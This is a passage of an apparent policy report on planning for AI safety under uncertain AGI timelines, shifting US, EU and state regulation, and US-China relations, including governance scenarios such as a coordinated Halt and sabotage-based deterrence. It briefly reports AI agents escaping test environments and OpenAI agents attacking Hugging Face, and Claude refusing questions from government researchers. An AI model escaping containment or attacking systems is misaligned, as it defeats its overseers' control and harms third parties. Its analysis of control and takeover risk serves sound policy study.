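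Better definitions and measurements would not settle every disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and have the same data often reach very different conclusions. Some think that larger versions of today's models will be enough for AGI, while others, such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun, think these models lack basic capacities such as planning. Forecasters also disagree on how much AI will speed up AI research and how quickly the economy will adopt it.

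No group of forecasters has a track record of predicting AGI, because it has not arrived. An analysis of 95 older predictions found that experts did no better than non-experts, and forecasters have often placed AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they made the forecast. The direction of change is more informative. The Metaculus median was about 2070 in 2020, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that all five groups of forecasters it compared had moved their estimates earlier, although none seemed especially reliable. These groups read the same news and one another's work, so their shared shift is weaker evidence than five independent shifts would be.

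Sarma and colleagues also rate the general shift as a strong signal and specific dates as a weak one, which seems right. Their review itself warrants some caution, because language models wrote most of the text, which the researchers then checked and revised, and because it defines high-level machine intelligence in two ways. One definition requires machines to outperform people at every task, while the other requires them only to carry out most professions as well as a typical person.

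### If progress stalls

A stall would give safety researchers more time, but it would also make their warnings less credible. Even an apparent stall can damage their credibility. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* described Washington as rapidly deciding that the model was a failure and that AGI was no longer a worry. The piece called GPT-5 clearly one of the best models available, and suggested that people who wanted American companies to win market share were encouraging the gloom. Frontier models kept improving over the following year, but safety groups that had tied their warnings to a date would still have found that year difficult. Tying a warning to a capability is safer, because the warning remains valid if the capability arrives late.

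Funding could fall as well, because the value of the donations that Anthropic's founders have pledged depends on the company's share price. If the shares lost two-thirds of their value, the unsold part of the pledge would shrink by the same proportion, and the founders might delay selling, hoping for a recovery. Developers that needed to save money might also cut their safety teams.

An investment slump can happen without a technical failure. Sarma and colleagues list tighter credit, public backlash and new regulation among the possible causes of another AI "winter", a long period of little progress. Lenders could pull back while models were still improving, and developers could keep training new ones in data centres they had already paid for. Safety groups would then lose funding while the danger was still growing. Donors can hedge against this by selling some shares early and setting aside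 the cash for several years of grants. They would miss some gains if the shares kept rising, but the groups they fund could keep working through a slump.

### If progress accelerates

If AI progress speeds up, slow research and legislation will arrive too late. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after it passed. If Kokotajlo is right that the gain from AI coding doubles every five months, it would grow about twelvefold in that time, and a programmer who is now twice as fast with AI as without it would be 13 times as fast. By the time the government's evaluators started work, the industry would be very different from the one Congress had in mind. On most of the AI Futures Project's estimates, a doctoral student who began a four-year safety project today would probably finish after the Automated Coder arrived.

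AI appears to be playing a larger part in AI research. Epoch AI found in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. But heavier use does not prove faster discovery. Sarma and colleagues point out that developers may need more automation just to keep progress at its present pace.

Experts may also be slow to notice an acceleration. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert expected the best model to handle 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview almost reached that level before the survey closed in May.

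### Dividing effort between timelines

Planners who are unsure which timeline to expect can divide their effort among several. One simple rule is to multiply each timeline's probability by the value of a unit of effort in that timeline, then divide effort in proportion to the products. Suppose short, medium and long timelines have probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, and a unit of effort is worth 3, 2 and 1 respectively. The products are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, which add up to 2, so short timelines get 45% of the effort, medium ones 40% and long ones 15%.

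These inputs are invented, and changing them makes a large difference.

| Chance of short, medium and long timelines | Worth of effort | Share of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, 40%, 30% | 3 : 2 : 1 | 45%, 40%, 15% |
| 10%, 40%, 50% | 3 : 2 : 1 | 19%, 50%, 31% |
| 30%, 40%, 30% | 1 : 2 : 2 | 18%, 47%, 35% |

The last row describes a group whose work takes years to finish. Short timelines are just as likely as in the first row, but the group can do little about them, so it spends much less of its effort on them.

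The rule also doesn't account for how quickly returns diminish. If the hundredth researcher were as useful as the first, it would be best to put all effort into short timelines, which have the highest product. The 45/40/15 split is best only if the value of extra effort halves each time the effort already committed doubles. If it falls to a quarter instead, the best split is about 40/37/23. The rule also assumes that each piece of work serves only one timeline, but some work, such as tests for dangerous abilities, is useful in all three.

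The main argument for planning mostly for short timelines is that preparing too early is easier to correct than preparing too late. A group that prepares for AGI in 2029 and finds in 2030 that it is still far away can change its plan, but a group that prepares for 2045 may have no time to adjust if AGI arrives much sooner. Preparing early also produces trained staff and better tests, which stay useful. Sarma and colleagues conclude that security measures should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous ability would be far worse than building the capacity to test for it earlier than needed.

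They also give the opposing arguments. Money spent on a distant danger is not available for present problems, and hasty regulation can favour large companies over small ones and discourage research whose loss nobody will notice. Comparing costs can justify almost any amount of precaution, since someone can defend each further dollar by pointing to a possible catastrophe. Forecasts of rapid progress can help make themselves true by attracting money and talent to AI development. A field that always plans only two years ahead will also neglect training and institutions that take ten years to develop.

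The possibility of short timelines is the strongest reason to prioritize work that can be finished in time and that nobody could do afterwards, such as securing a model before someone steals it. It is a much weaker reason for a safety group to spend all its savings by 2028, because the group would have nothing left if timelines turned out to be longer.

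## Testing the assumption that regulation stays stable

Suppose a safety group finished a three-year plan on 1 March 2024. The group was counting on three measures. President Biden's executive order on AI required the largest developers to share safety-test results with the government. SB 1047, a California bill, would have made those developers write safety plans and hire outside auditors. The European Union's AI Act was close to adoption and due to apply in stages over the next few years.

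| Rule | What happened | Time since the plan began |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 | 7 months |
| Biden's executive order | President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 | Under 11 months |
| EU dates for "high-risk" systems | The EU postponed them on 27 July 2026 | 29 months |

Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023, and Trump revoked it less than 15 months later. Its useful life was even shorter, because the Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules only four months before the revocation. A safety programme can easily need two or three years to raise money, hire specialists and build tests that officials trust.

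Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but exactly a year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but leaves out SB 1047's audits. A group that gave up on California after the veto would have missed the chance to influence SB 53.

The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that this law came into force only days before the duties were due to start. The duties, which cover uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, now start in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The rules for general-purpose models, which include the frontier models, stayed on schedule. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that developers' duties began in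 August 2025 and the power to fine them a year later. A plan that assumes "the AI Act" will apply on time is therefore too vague to test, because the assumption failed for a group working on hiring software but held for one working on frontier models.

### The rules in December 2026

The European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the agents that had escaped their test environments. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*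 cites unnamed people who say the Commission plans formal proceedings against both companies, though perhaps not until January.

In the United States, most binding rules on frontier developers come from the states. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Illinois also has its own law on frontier developers.

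These state laws would be at risk if Congress pre-empted them, or overrode them with federal law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, proposed a statement that federal rules already override some of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute.

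The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. This makes broad pre-emption of state laws less likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill, so that it overrides only state laws weaker than itself. She may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Her version would also require audits when AI systems help build their successors.

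A strict federal law is still far from passing. Even if every Democrat voted for it, supporters would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a Trump veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans. Planners who assume the election guarantees federal regulation would repeat the mistake of 2024 in the other direction.

The White House prefers voluntary measures. On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document that commits the companies to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors to review the audits. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's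 AI Strategy* (2026) finds that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding".

On 3 December the White House announced dates for carrying out the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, besides the year-end deadline for hiring an auditor. They also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January. The dates make the accord easier to check, but a company could meet all of them with a weak auditor and low standards.

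The British government announced in 2024 that it would seek legislation on the most powerful AI models, but there is still no frontier AI bill. A plan that relied on that promise has had no bill to build on for more than two years.

### Repeal, delay, non-enforcement and sudden tightening

Repealing a regulation removes a legal duty and can leave the people who prepared for that duty with nothing to do. It also weakens voluntary promises, since companies often make them to prevent stricter laws. Officials who knew the safety groups may lose their jobs, although their institutions can survive. For example, the Trump administration kept the US AI Safety Institute but renamed it and changed its mission.

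A state can repeal an AI law without losing in court or changing government. Colorado rewrote its 2024 AI Act after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, but before any court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC says the replacement drops many important safety and testing requirements. In Utah, a letter from the White House helped stop an AI bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent and then failed in the state Senate. Its author, the Republican Doug Fiefia, later unseated a senator with 69.5% of the vote and plans to bring the bill back.

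A delay may do more damage than its length suggests. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly. Companies therefore have 16 more months to release stand-alone systems that may never have to comply. Anyone relying on voluntary promises needs them to last until the duties start. Companies that prepared on time have paid for work their rivals could postpone. Access to government becomes more valuable during a delay because officials may reopen the text, but industry lobbyists have access too. The Legal 500 advises companies not to expect another extension because the new dates are fixed, but the old dates were also fixed before the Omnibus changed them.

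With non-enforcement, the law stays in place but nobody applies it, and planners can miss this for years if they only check whether the law still exists. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, a few days before the EU's new powers began, that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that Brussels had learned of some incidents from the press. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A duty to report incidents is of limited use if the company has not noticed them.

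It's too early to call this non-enforcement, since the AI Office sent its first requests within three weeks of getting its powers. But its case may be difficult because the AI Act has exemptions for research, and the agents escaped during internal tests. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The Commission may also hesitate to provoke Trump, who accuses it of using its technology laws against American companies.

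Weak enforcement also undermines voluntary promises, because a careful company sees its rivals break even binding rules without penalty. But it may give outside experts more influence, since a regulator with 36 evaluators has good reason to accept technical help. Groups that offer help should check that the regulator can act on their findings.

Rules can also tighten suddenly after an incident. Early in 2026, Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced sexual images of people without their consent. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* links the international outrage to an EU ban on AI systems that make such images. The ban is part of the Omnibus, the same law that delayed other duties. It was not in the Commission's draft, but the European Parliament proposed it during the negotiations, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). The ban took effect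 on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

Stricter rules may disrupt safety groups' plans even when the groups welcome them. A hasty law against AI agents that break into computers could stop researchers from testing whether agents can do it. Legislators may turn voluntary promises into legal duties, as California did when it required developers to publish safety frameworks. That helps if the promises were good, but it may make companies more cautious about making new ones. In a crisis, officials tend to call people they already know, so a group that waits until then to introduce itself will probably be too late.

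### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Plans that rely on government usually assume that officials will want more safety restrictions than developers do. In 2026 the US government punished a developer for keeping restrictions that officials wanted removed.

Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) recounts that the dispute began in February, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked Anthropic to drop its limits on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. This let his department, which the administration calls the Department of War, exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts and tell contractors to stop using them in their work for it.

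Anthropic challenged both designations and got opposite results. In August a federal judge in California struck down one as "unlawful retaliation" for the company's public statements, according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) attributes the difference to the laws' wording. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The Washington majority held that the second law does not require malice, but the dissenting judge thought it does. The majority also disagreed with the California judge on the facts, finding that the failed contract negotiation,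 not Anthropic's speech, led to the designation.

The government had a reasonable concern. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. People could die if a model refused a request during combat, and many people would object to giving a private company a veto over an elected government. But the department could have bought from another supplier without also restricting what its contractors used. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government kept using Anthropic's model after calling it a risk, which weakens the claim of urgency.

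On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The ruling stands for now, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that it could apply to other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

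Anthropic claims it lost billions of dollars in business, but no court has confirmed that figure. The designation did not ruin the company, which was able to sell shares in November. It had signed the White House accord four days after losing in the appeals court. One part of a government can therefore exclude a developer while another asks for its cooperation, so a plan that depends on "access to government" should specify which part. A smaller developer might not have survived such a dispute, and may drop its own restrictions to avoid one.

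### How planners can depend less on any one rule

One way to prepare for regulatory change is to work in several jurisdictions. The EU's rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule while the US government revoked its executive order on AI. Suppose, for illustration, that California, New York and the EU each have a 50% chance of keeping a useful rule for three years. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one rule survives is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. If the two state rules can only be removed together, by a federal law, the probability falls to 75%. Adding a third American state exposed to the same law would not raise it, so a planner would do better to add a jurisdiction outside the United States.

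Working in several places takes less effort if their laws are similar. Utah's failed bill, the FRONTIER Act and California's SB 53 all cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and all three deal with incident reports. A group that writes a good reporting form for one can reuse most of it elsewhere.

Planners can also choose projects whose results people would still want if the law disappeared. Suppose a group had begun training AI auditors in 2024 because it expected SB 1047 to become law. The veto would have removed its expected customers, but the companies that signed the accord now need auditors. If the group had instead trained staff only to complete the bill's paperwork, they would have been much harder to redeploy.

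Finally, they can draft laws before a crisis creates demand for them. The European Parliament could act quickly on sexual images partly because the Omnibus was already under negotiation. In the United States, the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House plans to respond rapidly to AI incidents and help write bills, so safety groups can take their drafts there. A useful draft has a likely sponsor, names the agency that would enforce it and protects legitimate safety testing. It also needs regular updates, especially if it contains a compute threshold. Preparing drafts for several kinds of incident makes sense, since Britain's experience with Covid-19 shows the danger of preparing only for the expected one.

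### The case for concentrating on one place

A small group that works in Brussels, Washington and several state capitals may not win in any of them. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the tech trade group CCIA. Large companies can afford to oppose bills one at a time. Their opponents need local allies, detailed knowledge of each legislature and people who will stay for years, which outsiders who arrive with a model bill don't have.

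Whether to concentrate people in one state depends on how the chance of success grows with effort. Suppose ten people in one state have a 40% chance of passing a law, but two people have only a 2% chance. Dividing the ten among five states then gives about a 10% chance of passing at least one law, so concentrating them is much better. If two people instead have a 15% chance, dividing the ten raises the chance of passing at least one law from 40% to about 56%, provided the five campaigns are independent.

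Lobbying probably looks more like the first case, because a bill that almost passes changes little by itself. Research and drafting look more like the second, since other groups can easily copy the results. A small group should therefore campaign in one or two places where it has a real chance, and publish its tests and draft laws for use everywhere. After November, it might choose one of the six states where Democrats have just gained full control. The group should still keep in touch with allies elsewhere, in case its chosen legislature turns against it.

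## Testing the assumption of geopolitical calm

If a safety law fails in one place, a safety group can often work in another, but a serious conflict between the United States and China would affect every jurisdiction at once. Most AI safety plans depend on four conditions in international politics, though few list any of these conditions: chips must keep reaching data centres, the two governments must keep talking, neither can be so afraid of falling behind that it gives up caution, and nobody can attack AI facilities.

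Plans need these conditions to different degrees. A developer that wants to use a short lead for safety work needs its government to allow this, which depends on how much that government fears China. The US-China deal in *AI 2040: Plan A* depends heavily on the talks. A chip shortage would slow frontier scaling and give safety researchers more time, but the most likely cause of a severe shortage is a war, which would also end the talks and make both sides more afraid.

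### Chip supply and Taiwan

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. It has started production in Arizona, but most of its advanced factories are still in Taiwan, and new ones take years to build.

A war over Taiwan would slow AI down without making it safer. Suppose a blockade cut off 90% of the world's new AI chips for a year in which the total computing power of installed chips would otherwise have grown by 150%. It would instead grow by about 15%. Developers could keep training models on existing chips, and the United States would keep its advantage in computing power, which might give China more reason to attack American data centres.

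Recent diplomacy gives some reason to expect calm. The think tank CSIS, in *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), judged that Xi's warnings about Taiwan at the Beijing summit in May were largely consistent with earlier Chinese statements, and that Beijing wanted to buy time. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that in November Trump told Xi the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". The Straits Times adds in *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) that Xi wants stable relations before a leadership congress in 2027. That motive may not last beyond the congress, so it gives little support to a plan that assumes calm until 2030.

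A war elsewhere can also threaten the supply. The war with Iran has put energy shipments through the Strait of Hormuz at risk, and in Shenzhen Trump spoke of a shared interest in keeping them flowing. Taiwan imports almost all its fuel, and gas from Qatar, one of its main suppliers, has to pass through the strait. American companies are also building large data centres in the Gulf, within range of Iranian missiles.

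### Export controls

China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea in late 2025, the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) that China would "effectively eliminate" its controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. China instead suspended measures for a year, so anyone who planned around the announcement would have mistaken a temporary pause for a permanent change. On 24 November 2026 China extended the suspension of the minerals ban, but only until 27 January 2027. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that exporters still need licences and that China still bans sales to the US military.

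Washington has tightened its own controls with a rule that took effect on 19 November. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* explains that the rule covers data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips, far fewer than a frontier training run needs. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* reports that shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences too, with an exemption for American companies.

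The rule could matter a great deal. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that rented foreign chips could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. But enforcement is in doubt, as a former OpenAI researcher claims that four Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars them from buying.

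Export controls can help a careful American developer by lengthening its lead, but they also give China more reason to fear falling behind and to make its own chips. According to AsiaOne, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best chips they can legally buy, because they were building their own chip industry. He thinks they are "probably many years behind". If they catch up, the United States will lose much of its influence over China's AI, and any agreement that tracks chips through a few suppliers will be harder to enforce.

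### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The U.S. and China agreed in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that they held the first talks in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. The Super Intelligence Dialogue and the promised channel for AI incidents followed at a summit later that month.

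The White House gave no starting date for the US-China channel on AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) said it was also unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. So far, only some US states require this.

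The November understanding on human involvement in military AI decisions is even less definite. Bessent announced it, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Xi did say that AI must always remain under human control, but this supports only the general principle in Bessent's account.

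Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations can bear. The talks may still be worthwhile. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former officials' view that Washington could learn more from them about China's progress and weaknesses. This benefit does not require the two sides to trust each other, so it is fairly safe to rely on.

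The current calm also depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. According to The Straits Times, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump leaves office in January 2029, but the arrangements could fail much sooner, because the trade truce and the suspension of the minerals ban both expire in January 2027. On 25 November, Washington also announced plans for a 20% tariff on China. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

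### Four ways governments could respond

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction.

In the first, Off Switch and Halt, governments build the ability to stop dangerous AI work everywhere and later use it. They would have to agree that the danger is real, know where the large stocks of chips are, and have legal power to shut projects down. The Halt might begin as an emergency response, continue as a pause of months or years, and become a moratorium lasting decades. The United States could pause alone and use the time to negotiate if it had a large lead over China, but with a small lead it would need China to pause at the same time. The AI Futures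 Project measured a lead of about four months, which is probably too small for the United States to pause alone for long, even if the true lead is somewhat larger. The main dangers are that someone abuses the off switch to seize power, or that better algorithms let people train dangerous models on unmonitored chips. If research made AI safe enough, countries might resume development through a single joint project, like the physics laboratory CERN.

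In the second scenario, a US National Project, the American government races to build superintelligence and use it to control AI development worldwide. It would need a large lead, protection against spies and saboteurs, and control over AI systems that improve themselves. It would then have to turn its technical lead into lasting dominance. The dangers include war, loss of control and a seizure of power at home. The project could switch to a Halt if its leaders realised it was going badly, but they would have to admit this in the middle of a race.

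Light-Touch resembles the world of 2025, with private companies in charge and little government intervention. For this to work, companies would have to keep their models safe from foreign spies, and defences would have to keep up with new weapons. Barnett and Scher doubt both, partly because biological weapons seem easier to make than to defend against. They expect Light-Touch to give way to a different scenario once governments see how much AI matters to national security. The US government has since set up the SI Force and asked OpenAI to limit a model's release. This fits their prediction, although most of the government's measures are still voluntary.

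In the fourth scenario, Threat of Sabotage, the United States and China each keep the other's AI below a dangerous level by threatening to disrupt its projects. Each would need to see the other's progress in time to act. Security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in the rival government, which would be difficult. The worst danger is that sabotage starts a war. If the two sides replaced spying with agreed inspections, they could move towards an off switch.

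| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian rule or similar lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher assigned these ratings themselves, and they conclude that only the first scenario avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. Their conclusion depends partly on their belief that advanced AI will escape human control by default and that solving alignment may take decades. A reader who thinks alignment is easier would give a lower estimate of the risk of losing control in a National Project, but would still have to worry about war.

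The ratings also apply to a Halt that countries have already agreed on. If an attempt to reach one had a 20% chance of success and failure left the world in Light-Touch, the risk of making the attempt would be mostly the risk of Light-Touch. Forcing a country that refused to join could also cause a war. Barnett and Scher partly answer these problems by asking governments only to build the off switch for now, which would also help against terrorists and rogue AI systems.

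### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is more optimistic about threats of sabotage. It argues that no superpower will accept a large disadvantage in AI, because a rival could threaten its survival either by gaining far more powerful AI or by losing control of its AI. Each superpower would therefore disable a threatening project before it finished. If superpowers know this, they have little to gain from racing for a monopoly. It calls this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both would be destroyed. It agrees with Barnett and Scher that a US race to superintelligence would be extremely dangerous.

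The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on detection. Satellites can detect a missile launch within minutes, but an AI project might make its crucial advance inside an ordinary data centre. Suppose spies need three months to recognise the advance, their government needs two to decide on a response, and its hackers need one to attack. The threat fails if the rival can turn its advance into a decisive advantage in less than six months. Frontier training still needs many thousands of chips, which helps spies find it, but it will be harder to find if developers learn to make the same progress with fewer chips.

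False alarms may be just as dangerous. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is running a threatening project. Suppose also that intelligence agencies would detect such a project 90% of the time, but would raise the alarm in 10% of the years without one. About two-thirds of their alarms would then be false (0.095 out of 0.14), so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually attack something harmless.

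Even a justified attack might not stop a project permanently. The victim could repair the damage and move the project somewhere more secret, so the attacker would have to strike again, perhaps with more force. Either side could mistake a cyberattack on a data centre's power supply for the start of a larger war. Developers also need better security to protect their models from theft, but it makes deterrence less reliable.

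Supporters of MAIM can reply that states already spy on one another and will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. This is a good reason to prepare for sabotage, for example by putting data centres far from cities and agreeing on how to report accidents, but a much weaker reason to trust that the threat of sabotage will keep AI safe.

### Planning for several worlds

In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026, Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman ask whether AI will advance to superintelligence or level off, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really racing to the frontier. Combining the answers gives eight possible worlds.

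They argue that every confident policy depends on hidden assumptions about these questions. People who prioritise frontier research assume that breakthroughs build on one another and are hard to copy, while people who want to spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite. Observatorio Global UDLAP, a site at a Mexican university, summarises their advice as choosing a base case and then testing policies against more dangerous alternatives.

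The method suits deep uncertainty better than relying on MAIM or any other single scenario. But Sullivan and Feldman want to protect America's advantage, which is a different goal from avoiding catastrophe. A policy could keep the United States ahead in all eight worlds and still frighten China into taking more risks. If China is not racing yet, such a policy might lead it to start. Safety planners can use the eight worlds, but they should judge each policy by its effect on the risk of an accident or war as well as on who leads.

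### How long arms-control agreements last

A Halt might have to last for decades, and two recent agreements suggest how difficult that would be. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. It took effect in February 2011 and expired in February 2026. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed, so they took place during only about nine of the treaty's 15 years. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, citing American support for Ukraine.

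The Iran nuclear deal failed sooner. Iran agreed in July 2015 to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. International inspectors repeatedly reported that it was keeping to the main limits, but Trump considered the deal too weak and withdrew the United States in May 2018, less than three years after it was agreed. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and UN sanctions returned that September.

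The two agreements collapsed because of a pandemic, a war over an unrelated issue and a change of president, not because inspectors found a secret arsenal. Better inspections would not have prevented any of those three events, so AI planners who work only on detecting cheating are neglecting much of what ends agreements.

Some agreements do last. Barnett and Scher mention the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme while it belonged to the convention, which had no inspectors. The Montreal Protocol is more encouraging, although companies had other chemicals to switch to. Barnett and Scher accept that AI is a harder case, because it will probably be very useful well before it becomes necessary to stop.

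If an agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has only about a 36% chance of lasting 20 years. For an 80% chance, the yearly risk would have to be about 1.1%. Negotiators should therefore plan for an agreement's collapse. If countries paused training for three years but kept multiplying their computing power by 2.5 each year, they would have about 16 times as much when the pause collapsed, and the race could resume much faster than before. If an agreement also limited stocks of chips, its collapse would be less dangerous, but it would be harder to negotiate.

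### Why conflict can help or hurt cooperation

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Within ten months they had set up a hotline between their capitals and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. The war in Ukraine instead weakened arms control, as Russia suspended its participation in the New START treaty in 2023.

A crisis makes governments more likely to believe in the danger but less likely to trust each other. Cooperation is more likely if both governments see the danger as shared and are still in contact. An accident such as the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face is therefore more likely to lead to an agreement than an attack that Washington blames on Beijing. If the agents had shut down a Chinese hospital instead, China would have had to decide quickly whether to believe it was an accident. The incident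 channel could help with this if it exists when such an incident happens and Chinese officials believe what they are told.

Talks can survive a lot of hostility. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that before Trump visited Beijing in May, his government had punished three Chinese firms for satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces. A White House memo had also accused Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" theft of American AI. The two governments still agreed to talk about AI safety. But both had strong economic reasons to stay on good terms, and a war over Taiwan would remove most of those reasons.

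International proposals, like draft laws, have to be ready before a crisis. Triolo suggests staffing the incident channel with technical people, who could get to know their counterparts while relations are good. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still no concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start a war or make one worse. Without them, negotiators would have to work out during a crisis what they most needed to prevent.

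## Building scenarios and trying a plan against them

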